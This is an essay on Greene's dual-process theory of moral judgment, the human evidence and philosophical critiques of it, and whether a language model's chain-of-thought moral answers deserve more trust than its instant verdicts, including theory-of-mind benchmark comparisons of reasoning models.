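# Fast verdicts and chain-of-thought reasoning in AI moral judgment: Greene's debunking argument and its critics

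## Greene's two kinds of moral thinking, and two ways a model can answer

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard University, and his colleagues proposed the dual-process theory of moral judgment in the early 2000s to explain why people give opposite answers to two seemingly similar problems. According to the theory, some moral verdicts come from quick, automatic emotional reactions and others from slower, controlled reasoning. Greene went on to argue that the quick reactions deserve less trust, especially on problems people have little experience with, and philosophers have disputed that argument ever since.

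The dispute over Greene's argument now extends to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can answer a moral question at once or write out its reasoning first. The two answers can differ, so anyone who asks a model for moral advice, or trains one, has to decide which to go by. Whether Greene's argument can settle that choice depends first on what his theory claims about people and how well the theory has held up.

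### The switch and the footbridge

Both problems belong to a family of thought experiments that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen. Hitting a switch sends it down a side track, where it kills one workman instead. In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very large stranger. The only way to save the five is to push him off, so that his body stops the trolley and he dies. Researchers use the term "sacrificial dilemmas" for cases in which harming one person would save several others.

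Most people say yes to the switch and no to the push. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, describe this pattern as well replicated. Berker notes in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that in the version Greene's group gave its subjects, the person at the switch is the trolley's driver, whereas many retellings make that person a bystander. Thomson came to think this difference matters, and argued in 2008 that a driver may turn the trolley but a bystander may not.

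Philosophers have mostly treated the pair as a puzzle about justification. They assume that both common verdicts are right and look for a principle that explains why, but for nearly every principle proposed, someone has devised another trolley case as a counterexample. Greene and his colleagues instead asked what goes on in people's heads when they answer.

### The dual-process theory

Their theory sorts both verdicts and mental processes, and it sorts verdicts by content. Consequentialism is the family of ethical views on which the rightness of an act depends on its results. Much of the psychological literature uses the word "utilitarian" instead, after the best-known of these views. Deontological ethics holds that duties and rights can forbid an act even when it would do the most good. Greene calls a verdict characteristically consequentialist if basic consequentialist principles easily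 justify it, as they justify hitting the switch. He calls a verdict characteristically deontological if it favours the conclusions typical of duty-based ethics, as a refusal to push does. These labels describe the verdict and do not imply that the person believes either theory. Berker points out that the labels are not parallel, because nearly every deontologist also approves of hitting the switch, and that approval still counts as characteristically consequentialist.

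Greene sorts mental processes into emotional and "cognitive" ones, using scare quotes because emotion processes information too. Emotional processing uses representations that directly push a person towards or away from an action. It is fast, needs little information and responds to particular subject matters. "Cognitive" processing uses neutral representations that prompt no behaviour on their own. It is slow and flexible, and people use it for abstract reasoning, problem solving and self-control, at least outside morality.

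Greene's hypothesis is that emotional processes drive characteristically deontological judgments, "cognitive" processes drive characteristically consequentialist ones, and the two compete to determine the overall verdict. On this account, someone who considers the switch case calmly adds up the lives at stake and approves. The push case prompts the same calculation, but an emotional response overrides it. The idea that reason and passion conflict was already commonplace when David Hume attacked it in the eighteenth century. Greene added a reversal of the usual pairing, in which philosophers associated duty with reason and good consequences with the sentiments.

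In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) argues that a deeper understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. Berker had already denied that neuroscience contributes anything to such arguments. The theory of two kinds of moral thinking is itself a testable claim about causes.

### What the human experiments found

In 2001 Greene's group put people in an fMRI scanner, which tracks oxygenated blood as a sign of neural activity. The two experiments had nine participants each and used roughly fifty to sixty short problems. Some were "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge, some were "impersonal" ones like the switch, and some had nothing to do with morality (in one, a farm worker chooses between ten bushels of turnips and twenty). For each problem, participants had 46 seconds to read three screens of text and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate".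 Personal dilemmas brought more activity in areas that researchers associate with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate. Impersonal dilemmas brought more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal lobe, which researchers associate with working memory and reasoning.

The 2001 scans are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) observe in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that the differences lay between kinds of scenario. The scans did not show that people who approved of an action used different brain regions from people who rejected it, and the theory is about what produces each answer. A larger study in 2004, with thirty-two new subjects, did compare answers. On difficult personal dilemmas, consequentialist answers were associated with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, as the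 theory predicts. They were also associated with activity in the posterior cingulate, one of the emotional areas, which is awkward for the theory. Greene conceded that some emotion probably enters consequentialist judgment too, and suggested that it works there more like a currency than an alarm. Berker finds no support for that contrast beyond Greene's own introspection.

The theory also predicted that approving of the push would take longer than refusing, because anyone who approves has to override an emotional reaction. The 2001 figures seemed to confirm this. On personal dilemmas, "appropriate" answers took 6.8 seconds on average and "inappropriate" answers took 5.0. But the personal dilemmas varied widely. One was about whether an architect may push a hateful boss off a building to be rid of him. Almost everyone quickly said no to cases like that, which lowered the average time for refusals.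 Jonathan McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 and found that the prediction had failed. Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, granted that they had "convincingly overturned" his group's interpretation of the response times.

The method of sorting the dilemmas was also flawed. A dilemma counted as personal if the action could be expected to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, other than by deflecting an existing threat onto them. Greene summarized this as "me hurt you". The philosopher Frances Kamm gives a counterexample. Five people sit on a giant turntable in the trolley's path, and you can push the turntable so that it swings them clear but crushes a bystander. All three conditions hold, yet Kamm judges that you may push, which is the consequentialist verdict. Deontologists also object to lies and broken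 promises, which cause no bodily harm. And when Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five professional moral philosophers to classify the original dilemmas, a majority saw a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only five of nineteen personal cases and ten of twenty-two impersonal ones. Greene has since called the criteria "clearly wrong". This problem is probably more serious than the one with the response times, because the interpretation of the 2001 scans depends on the sorting.

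In 2008, Greene's group ran a more direct test. If consequentialist answers need controlled thought, a second task that occupies the mind should interfere with them. The group gave people a demanding task while they answered difficult personal dilemmas, which slowed their consequentialist answers but not their deontological ones. The theory also predicts that the share of consequentialist answers should fall, but it did not. The group suggested that people were pushing through the interference. Adina Roskies and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied that this explanation makes sense only if people knew beforehand that they wanted to reach the consequentialist answer.

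Later experiments have not settled this. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) found no significant effect of mental load or time pressure. Among about 1,100 people, those under time pressure gave consequentialist answers 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent for those who had to wait. But *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) lists several experiments in which mental load did reduce the share of consequentialist answers.

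The evidence from brain damage has held up best. Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues reported in 2007 that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region important for emotion, approve of personal harms such as the push more often than other people do. They also decide faster and show weaker skin-conductance responses, a measure of bodily arousal, according to a 2018 review of lesion studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*. Patients with hippocampal damage show nearly the opposite pattern. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that these patients approved of consequentialist options less often than controls and showed more arousal.

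Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza pointed out that Koenigs's patients had also lost part of the dorsolateral region that Greene ties to reasoning. But an experiment that didn't rely on brain damage supports the same conclusion as the lesion study. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno showed people either a funny television clip or a dull documentary. Those who saw the funny clip approved of the push more often, but the clip had no comparable effect on approval of the switch.

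There is decent evidence that emotion contributes to the refusal to push. The theory's other claim, that approval needs reasoning, has held up less well.

### Is the slow answer the consequentialist one?

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this in *The intuitive greater good* (2019) by asking people for each answer twice. People gave the first answer under time pressure while doing a memory task, then could take as long as they liked over the second. Most people whose final answer was consequentialist had already given that answer the first time, so they had apparently not needed to reason their way out of a deontological reaction.

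Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that the research compared the wrong things. In the footbridge case, the consequentialist answer is counterintuitive and the deontological answer is intuitive. Any difference between people who push and people who refuse might therefore come from going against intuition, whatever the content of the verdict. Testing this requires cases where the consequentialist answer is the intuitive one, as in some cases about lying. Immanuel Kant held that one must not lie even to prevent a murder. Most people find it obvious that one should lie in that situation, so Kant's deontological answer is the harder one to reach.

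*Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* (Kahane, 2014) describes an imaging study that Kahane and his colleagues built on this idea. Eighteen independent judges first gave their unreflective answers, and a verdict counted as intuitive if at least thirteen of them gave it. The researchers then scanned other people as they answered footbridge-like cases and lying cases. Approving of the push and refusing to tell a life-saving lie went with strikingly similar patterns of brain activity, although the first verdict is consequentialist and the second is strictly deontological. Kahane concludes that only a "banal" dual-process model survives, in which intuitive judgments tend to be automatic and counterintuitive ones tend to take deliberation. That model gives no support to consequentialism.

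Kahane's own data only partly support even the banal model. Counterintuitive answers felt harder to the people who gave them, but in general they took no longer and involved no extra activity in the brain areas usually linked to reasoning. In support of Greene's side, Joseph Paxton and colleagues, including Greene, found that people who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers to non-moral puzzles gave more consequentialist answers both to a personal dilemma and to one of Kahane's lying cases. Kahane calls this interesting but notes that it rests on a single dilemma of each type.

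Kahane has a further argument that doesn't depend on brain scans. Suppose that people who approve of the push do think harder. They are probably weighing a duty to save against a duty not to kill, and conclude after some struggle that the duty to save is stronger in this case. The extra thought can't be about the numbers, since seeing that five is more than one takes no effort and people who refuse to push see it too. Weighing duties against each other is a standard deontological picture of moral thought, which W. D. Ross defended in 1930. A person can therefore reach a characteristically consequentialist verdict through reasoning that is not consequentialist at all, and we can't tell this from the verdict alone.

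In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) instructed some people to go with their gut and others to think of reasons that would justify their answers. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, made up of twelve basic scenarios in four versions each. A norm forbids the action in two of the versions and demands it in the other two. Within each pair, the action does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. The footbridge dilemma has only one of these four combinations, so a "consequentialist" answer to it might also come from someone who cares little about the norm or who simply likes to act.

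The analysis, which goes by the name of the CNI model, treats each answer as the end of a short cascade. With probability C the answer follows the consequences. If it does not, then with probability N it follows the norm. If it follows neither, then with probability I the person prefers to do nothing. For a footbridge-like version, in which a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, the chance of approval is therefore

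C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

In the first experiment, the people who answered intuitively had C = 0.20, N = 0.40 and I = 0.48. The formula gives an approval rate of about 0.45, or 5.4 approvals in twelve dilemmas, and the actual average was 5.27.

Thinking about reasons raised N in all three experiments, from 0.40 to 0.49 among 165 people, from 0.56 to 0.62 among 249, and from 0.61 to 0.67 in the last, which had 503 people in three groups. It had no consistent effect on C. The groups took about equally long once the researchers excluded a few extreme cases, so extra time does not explain the rise in N. The third group in the last experiment thought about their intuitions instead of their reasons, and their N did not rise. The groups did not differ significantly on the footbridge-like versions alone in any of the experiments, so a researcher who used only the classic dilemmas would have missed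 the effect.

This finding is limited evidence against the idea that more reasoning means less deontology. The people in the reasoning groups expected to have to explain themselves, and a rule may be easier to cite than a calculation. Quinlan and Cohen add that the CNI model is built on some of the assumptions it might seem to test, for example that anyone who attends to consequences will always give the answer that the researchers have marked as consequentialist.

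Greene has also revised his view. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he accepts that De Neys makes "a compelling case" that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still holds that they involve two distinct processes, one emotional and one rational, and relies mainly on the lesion studies to support this. His theory now depends much less on speed. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants to apply it to machines, because the contrast between quick and slow answers is what makes the comparison attractive.

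### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model is a large neural network that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each token that might come next. A program picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. If q is the question and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

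P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A model gives an instant verdict when its reply starts with the answer. For example, a user might describe the footbridge case and tell the model to reply only "yes" or "no". The verdict then depends on the probabilities for the first token, which the network computes by passing the question through a fixed number of layers. If "no" gets 0.7 and "yes" gets 0.3, the model will answer "no" about seven times in ten when asked the same question many times. If the model goes on to explain its verdict, the explanation cannot have helped produce it, because it comes afterward.

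A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, reverses the order. The model first writes text about the problem, perhaps listing who would die and which duties are in play, and gives its answer at the end. Each token of the trace becomes part of the input for every token after it. This matters because language models are "memory-less functions", as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, put it: what the model works from at each step is the text so far. Writing r for the trace and a for the answer, and summing over all the traces the model might write,

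P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r).

A reasoning trace can help a model the way paper helps with long division. It lets the network run many more times before answering, and it stores intermediate results for later runs to use. But the trace may not improve the answer, or even affect it. If P(a | q, r), the probability of answer a given question q and trace r, is nearly the same for every r, then the trace has little effect on the answer, however thoughtful it looks.

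Users first obtained traces by asking for them, either with an instruction to think step by step or with a few worked examples in the prompt. Many models now have a thinking mode, a setting that makes them write a trace before they answer. Developers also train some models specifically to write long traces, and these are called reasoning models. Like other models, a reasoning model first learns to predict an enormous body of text, then learns to follow instructions from sample answers and from ratings of its own answers. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model receives a problem with an answer that a program can check, typically in mathematics or programming, and writes many traces, each ending in an answer. The training procedure scores the answers and adjusts the network to raise the average of R(a), the reward for the answer,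 over the traces and answers the model produces. This makes traces that ended in a correct answer more probable.

The reward in this set-up usually depends only on the answer, so training favors traces that lead to correct answers, whether or not they accurately record how the network reached them. No program can check an answer to the footbridge case, so developers shape a model's moral answers largely through ratings from people or from other models that apply written guidelines. The habit of reasoning at length, learned on problems with checkable answers, carries over to these moral questions.

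If a model has a thinking mode, an experimenter can put the same question to the same network with reasoning on and off, and compare the verdicts. Experimenters can't make this comparison as cleanly with people. If the model answers "no" to the push immediately but "yes" after two pages of reasoning, is there reason to trust the "yes" more because it came after reasoning?

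## The case for trusting explicit reasoning over fast verdicts

Greene thinks people should trust explicit reasoning over gut reactions when a problem is unfamiliar. In a 2013 talk, he compared gut reactions to a digital camera's automatic settings for common situations, such as portraits and landscapes. These settings are efficient but inflexible. He compared conscious reasoning to manual mode, where the photographer adjusts everything by hand, which is flexible but inefficient. He thinks good moral judgment needs both. In remarks on the website Edge, he grants that manual mode takes fiddling and leaves room for mistakes. But a photographer who wants an off-centre, out-of-focus subject in low light has to use it, because no automatic setting will produce that picture.

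The comparison gives no rule for when to switch. Greene's 2014 paper supplies one.

### From psychology to moral advice

In that paper Greene describes a "direct route" and an "indirect route" by which science can bear on ethics. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science*, describes and rejects both.

The direct route combines a finding about what influences a judgment with a moral assumption about what ought to influence it. If juries in death-penalty cases respond to race, and they ought not to, then some of their decisions are bad. Greene concedes that this argument from a morally irrelevant factor only applies values people already hold, and he intends his second example to challenge their values. Joe and Jane are relatives who lost touch in childhood, fell in love as adults and take precautions against having a child with a genetic disease. Suppose people condemn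 the couple because of an emotional response that evolved to prevent birth defects. Birth defects are not a special issue here, so Greene concludes that we ought not to condemn the couple if nobody has any other reason to.

Lott replies that the argument doesn't need the evolutionary story. A good reason to condemn the couple would justify the condemnation wherever it came from, and without a good reason the condemnation is unjustified whether or not evolution explains it. This seems right about Joe and Jane, since Greene's premise includes the condition that no other reason exists. The objection has less force when people can't tell which reasons are good, because the reliability of whatever produced the judgment may then be the best evidence they have.

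The indirect route is about reliability. Its central premise is Greene's No Cognitive Miracles Principle, which holds that when a moral problem is unfamiliar, we ought to rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious, controlled reasoning, "lest we bank on cognitive miracles" (quoted in Dale, 2020, *Neurons and normativity*). Greene argues that automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them, and he knows of three ways this can happen. Genes pass on our ancestors' experience, as with a fear of snakes. Culture passes on other people's experience, as with a fear of guns in someone whom no gun has harmed. We also learn from our own experience, as a child learns about hot stoves by touching one. If a problem is outside the reach of all three, a reliable instinct about it would be a remarkable coincidence.

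Greene therefore defines an unfamiliar problem as one with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. Nobody has a complete list of what evolution and culture have taught us, so he suggests making an educated guess from two signs. A problem is probably unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do and their disagreement doesn't seem to come from different beliefs about the non-moral facts. His examples include climate change, global terrorism and bioethics, and he strongly suspects that the trolley cases are unfamiliar too. Personal violence, by contrast, is an age-old problem, and people's quick responses to it usually serve them well.

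Greene uses his dual-process theory to get from the No Cognitive Miracles Principle to consequentialism. If reasoning favours consequentialist answers, we should lean towards them on unfamiliar problems. The human evidence leaves it in doubt whether reasoning does favour them, but the principle does not depend on this. Greene stresses that it presupposes nothing about what is morally good or bad. Someone can accept the advice to reason about unfamiliar problems and leave open which moral theory the reasoning will favour.

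The principle still implies, surprisingly, that people with blunted emotional responses should sometimes make better decisions than healthy people. Greene tentatively suggests patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, psychopaths, and people who have trouble identifying their own emotions as examples. He uses this to explain why he isn't embarrassed that such people tend to agree with consequentialists about the footbridge case.

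Dale argues that no usable line separates familiar problems from unfamiliar ones. Greene treats driving as unfamiliar to a learner, but Dale replies that a learner already has evolved hand-eye coordination and childhood experience of riding in cars. And if culture can teach us to fear guns, which are also a recent invention, it can teach us something about traffic. Almost every problem is familiar if a little relevant experience is enough to make it so, and almost every problem is unfamiliar if a little novelty is enough, because no two decisions arise in quite the same circumstances. Dale concludes that philosophers should abandon the distinction.

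Dale's conclusion is stronger than his examples support. Greene's principle is to rely "less" on quick responses and "more" on explicit reasoning, so we can trust a quick response less the further a case is from the experience behind it. Dale's examples do show that two reasonable people could apply the principle to the same case and disagree about how unfamiliar it is.

### Good data and a good trainer

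Greene later described in more detail what kind of history makes an intuition trustworthy, and this account is the easiest to apply to machines. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) replies to the philosopher Peter Railton, who had argued that moral intuitions deserve more credit because sophisticated learning produces them. Greene agrees that people learn their intuitions. He once suggested that an innate response explains the reaction to the footbridge case, but he now thinks learning plays the dominant role.

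Learning produces good intuitions only when the learner has good data, meaning a representative set of cases, and a good trainer, meaning feedback that matches our values. Greene illustrates both conditions with fishing. Practice in the Caribbean may prepare someone to fish in the Mediterranean but not to fish through ice in Manitoba. The instructor also has to know which fish are worth catching, however many the learner encounters.

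He uses a distinction from computer science to explain what goes wrong. In "model-free" learning (the term has nothing to do with language models), an animal attaches a value directly to an action because it brought rewards in the past. In "model-based" learning, the animal learns what leads to what and chooses actions by their expected results. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it is full, and put it back by the lever. A rat that chose by expected results would stop pressing, but under some conditions the rat goes on, because pressing has acquired a value of its own.

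Greene thinks that the refusal to push the man off the footbridge has the same source. Violence nearly always has bad results, so people learn to recoil from it. The footbridge case stipulates that violence will have the best available result, which hardly ever happens in the world where people learned that reaction. Greene says that such intuitions give "the right answers to the wrong questions". In public controversies, intuitions more often go wrong because of who taught them. People learn which views their own group rewards, and when the intuitions of two groups conflict, at least half of them must be wrong.

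In the same paper he corrects his camera comparison. A real camera's settings do not change after it leaves the factory, whereas people keep learning. A better comparison would be a camera that adjusts its automatic settings according to which photographs the owner keeps and which she deletes. She still has to take the next picture with whatever settings it has by then. A language model works much like this, because ratings of its answers adjust the network during training, and the resulting network is then used to answer whatever question comes next.

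### The argument for language models

Greene's argument is about people. A reconstruction for language models would run as follows.

1. A model's instant verdict comes from dispositions that training fixed in its network.
2. Such dispositions are reliable only on problems similar to those on which the training signal tracked right answers.
3. Unfamiliar moral problems are not similar to those problems.
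4. Explicit reasoning can respond to features of a case even if training supplied no tested response to them.
5. So on unfamiliar moral problems, a model's reasoned answer deserves more weight than its instant verdict.

The first premise describes how language models work. The requirement that the training signal tracked right answers restates Greene's two conditions from 2017, and the claim that unfamiliar problems don't meet it adapts his 2014 definition of such problems. The fourth premise is his claim about manual mode. Greene makes these claims about people, and the reconstruction extends them to neural networks. The conclusion is only about which answer to trust, not about whether reasoning also moves models towards consequentialism.

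The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises as they stand, because reasoning that can respond to new features may respond to them badly. A little arithmetic shows what is missing. Take a set of yes-or-no questions that have right answers. Suppose that the instant verdict is right on a share p of them, the reasoned answer is right on a share q, and both are right on a share b. The two answers differ only when exactly one of them is right. The reasoned answer is the right one on a share q − b, and the instant verdict on a share p − b. When they differ, the chance that the reasoned answer is right is therefore

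(q − b) / (p + q − 2b),

which is above one half exactly when q is greater than p.

So the reasoning only has to be better than a disposition with no relevant history behind it. As a made-up example, suppose that on unfamiliar problems the instant verdict is right half the time (p = 0.5), the reasoned answer is right 60% of the time (q = 0.6), and both are right 40% of the time (b = 0.4). When the two differ, the reasoned answer is right two times in three. On familiar problems, the instant verdict can easily be the more reliable of the two. If p is 0.95, q is 0.92 and b is 0.90, it is right in five out of seven disagreements.

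Suppose, as a familiar case, that a man asks a chatbot whether he may pretend to be ill to get out of helping a friend move house. The model was trained on a huge number of stories and advice columns about small lies and broken promises, and the people who rate answers to such questions mostly agree. An instant "no" is therefore based on good data and good feedback. Reasoning might even make the answer worse. As Greene points out, each extra step in working out consequences is another chance to make a mistake, and where habit is good enough, someone who calculates risks "over thinking". The chatbot might reason that the friend has other helpers and that the man is tired, and end by approving the lie.

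An unfamiliar case might involve a hospital program that has processed ten years of an unconscious patient's messages and forecasts that he would refuse further treatment. His wife is sure that he would want it. A model that answers at once might side with the wife, because families usually speak for patients who can't speak for themselves. That rule normally works partly because the family knows best what the patient wanted. That may not be true here, much as the usual link between violence and bad results doesn't hold in the footbridge case.

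A trace can break the problem into smaller questions, such as whether the wife has a say because of what she knows or because she has a stake of her own in the decision, how accurate the program is about choices the patient never wrote about, and whether he agreed to let anyone analyse his messages. Each of these questions is more familiar than the case as a whole. Dale observes that even novel problems have familiar parts, which makes it hard to draw a line between novel and familiar problems. The same observation helps to explain how reasoning could make progress on a new problem. The trace may still end in the wife's favour, but the answer would then rest on something about this case, and a reader could evaluate the reasons, which an instant verdict doesn't allow.

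However, the same network produces both the fast verdict and the written reasoning. If training led it to give a patient's privacy the wrong weight, that error will affect the reasoning too. Greene says the same of people. He sees no reason why longer deliberation has to weed out bad intuitions, and he argues that unless we understand how our intuitions are likely to go wrong, the result may be a compromise between good and bad ones. The argument for trusting a model's explicit reasoning is therefore strongest in cases like the hospital one, where the considerations are familiar and only their combination is new.

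Unfamiliarity is also harder to judge for a language model than for a person. Greene counts the footbridge case as unfamiliar because no ordinary person has had to decide whether to push a stranger off a footbridge, but a language model has trained on decades of philosophical writing about it. Philosophers disagree about the case, however, so a large amount of their writing does not provide a training signal that tracked the right answer. Of Greene's two signs of unfamiliarity, persistent disagreement seems to apply to models better than recency does.

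Even wide agreement among people might not be enough. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine how arguments that challenge human values on the basis of their evolutionary origins affect the problem of properly aligning highly capable AI systems with values. In their view, evolutionary debunking makes the problem harder even to pose, limits what could count as a solution, and makes a solution harder to carry out. This is a different subject from the choice between instant and reasoned answers, but it bears on the demand for a good trainer. If evolution distorted the moral judgments of the people who rate a model's answers, the training signal could be wrong even about familiar problems, and a reasoning trace that draws on the same values would contain the same error.

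### Does the skill carry over to ethics?

The demand for a relevant training history applies to reasoning as well as to instant verdicts. Reasoning models learned to write traces largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and answers in ethics can't be checked in the same way. Ethics may therefore fall outside what these models were trained to reason about. Anyone who distrusts an instant verdict outside its training history has to explain why the trace deserves more trust there.

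A partial answer is that much of the work in a moral problem resembles the work in a checkable one. Someone has to keep track of who did what, predict the results of each option and notice when two claims conflict. In the hospital case, whether the program's forecasts are accurate for choices the patient never wrote about is a factual question. Practice on checkable problems could plausibly help with all of this, but it gives much less assurance about the final weighing of one consideration against another. Greene makes a related point with a rat whose favourite food contains a slow, undetectable poison. The rat will die whether it acts from habit or plans ahead, because either way it treats the food as good. Planning helps only in that the rat could use information about the poison if someone supplied it.

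A defender might add that people can't check their moral reasoning against known answers either, yet Greene recommends manual mode to them because it is a general-purpose system. If the lack of such a check ruled out trusting a model's moral reasoning, it would seem to rule out trusting ours too. This reply is fair, but it assumes that a model's reasoning is also general-purpose, an assumption that can be tested.

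Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, ran such a test on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Moral judgments often depend on what someone knew or intended, so theory of mind is closer to ethics than algebra is, though it is not ethics and the test questions have right answers. They compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones on three sets of questions. HiToM uses stories with deceptive characters to test beliefs nested up to four levels deep ("Where does Anne think Bob thinks the apple is?" has two levels). ToMATO covers the mental states of speakers in conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. The scores below are the share of correct answers, first without reasoning and then with it.

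| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 0.607 → 0.747 | 0.822 → 0.817 | 0.797 → 0.818 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 0.607 → 0.547 | 0.822 → 0.792 | 0.797 → 0.803 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 0.694 → 0.549 | 0.782 → 0.749 | 0.763 → 0.801 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 0.558 → 0.481 | 0.705 → 0.648 | 0.674 → 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 0.586 → 0.680 | 0.732 → 0.714 | 0.754 → 0.775 |

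Reasoning did better in every comparison on ToMBench, worse in every comparison on ToMATO, and worse in three of the five on HiToM. The two Qwen rows are the most informative because each compares the same network with and without reasoning. The other rows compare different networks, which may differ in more than their reasoning.

Longer reasoning often went with worse results. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on HiToM cluster in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. When Gong and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort setting, its HiToM score fell from 0.838 to 0.693, though its scores on the other two sets barely changed. They conclude that prolonged deliberation backfires on complex social problems. But where they could, they capped responses at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English, so some of the long failures might be responses that were cut off before reaching an answer.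 Either explanation would fit their result with Qwen3-8B. When they stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose to 0.706, well above its score with reasoning either off or unrestricted.

Short reasoning did better in a separate experiment on HiToM, in which the researchers prompted ordinary models to reason step by step before answering. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 0.665 to 0.723, and Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off improved from 0.525 to 0.647. This supports the fourth premise, since writing something down first helped. It also suggests that a longer trace is not better just because it is longer.

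Another of their findings is more worrying for moral dilemmas. When the researchers removed the multiple-choice options from HiToM, the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on rose sharply. From the traces, they concluded that the models had been looking for the listed option that seemed to fit best instead of working the answer out from the story. Sacrificial dilemmas usually come with two listed options, and if models approach them the same way, they might reach a reasoned "yes" to the footbridge case by matching an option rather than weighing the case.

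All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But if reasoning skill carried over automatically from mathematics to everything else, reasoning should not have done worse in all five comparisons on ToMATO. On the hardest HiToM questions, which involve beliefs nested four deep, Qwen3-32B got 49 right only with reasoning on and 39 right only with reasoning off. Reasoning was therefore right on 56 per cent of the questions that only one mode got right. This advantage is small, and the researchers could measure it only because they had the correct answers.

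## Berker's case that how a judgment arises does not settle its worth

Nobody has a list of correct answers to moral dilemmas, so Greene has to argue from how people reach a verdict to how much to trust it. Berker, a philosopher at Harvard, attacked this kind of inference in 2009, five years before Greene published his principle about unfamiliar problems. He was responding to Greene's earlier essays and to a 2005 article by the philosopher Peter Singer. Greene and Singer both held that brain research gives us good reason to discount our deontological intuitions about cases, but not our consequentialist ones.

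Berker supposes, for the sake of his main argument, that something like the dual-process theory is true, and asks what would follow about whether it is wrong to push the man. In his view, nothing follows without a judgment about which features of the case matter morally, and once that judgment is made, the brain research adds nothing to the argument.

### Three arguments Berker calls bad

Berker first deals with three arguments that he thinks Greene and Singer don't really rely on, though the two sometimes use them for rhetorical force. The crudest of the three has a single premise.

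- Premise: Deontological intuitions come from emotion, while consequentialist intuitions involve abstract reasoning.
- Conclusion: So deontological intuitions have no normative force, while consequentialist ones do.

An intuition has normative force if it counts for something when we work out what we ought to do. The argument that deontological intuitions lack this force because they come from emotion works only if emotional intuitions are less reliable than reasoned ones, and their emotional origin gives no reason to believe that. Many philosophers, including Martha Nussbaum, think emotions are an important way of finding out what matters. They may be wrong, but calling an intuition emotional doesn't show that they are. Berker adds that consequentialist answers were also associated with activity in a brain area linked to emotion, so emotion can't discredit only the deontological ones.

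A more careful argument appeals to heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to reach an answer quickly from little information.

1. Deontological intuitions come from emotion, while consequentialist intuitions involve abstract reasoning.
2. Outside morality, emotional processes tend to use quick and therefore unreliable heuristics.
3. So the emotional processes behind deontological intuitions use unreliable heuristics.
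4. So deontological intuitions are unreliable, while consequentialist ones are not.

This argument goes wrong when it moves from other subjects to morality. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky could identify faulty shortcuts in people's reasoning about probability because they knew the right answers. In ethics, the two sides disagree about what the right answers are. Berker asks how anyone could call an intuition a sloppy shortcut to the moral truth without already knowing something about that truth.

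Berker also has smaller objections to dismissing judgments because they rely on shortcuts. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that shortcuts often do better than slow deliberation, even outside ethics. People who approve of hitting the switch don't work out every consequence, so they probably use shortcuts as well. Some shortcuts never fail, such as adding up a number's digits to check whether 3 divides it. The digits of 4,371 add up to 15, which is divisible by 3, so 4,371 is too.

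The last of the three arguments is about evolution.

- Premise: Our emotional deontological intuitions are by-products of evolution, adapted to surroundings we no longer live in.
- Conclusion: So deontological intuitions have no normative force, while consequentialist ones do.

Singer argues that people developed an immediate emotional response to violence at close quarters because our ancestors lived in small groups, where the only way to hurt someone was to hit, push or strangle them, or to use a stick or a stone. Berker replies that consequentialist intuitions are presumably products of evolution too, directly or indirectly. So is our capacity for mathematics and science, which anyone who argues from scientific findings has to trust. A judgment could also come from evolution or culture and still have a rational basis, though Singer wants to separate the two kinds.

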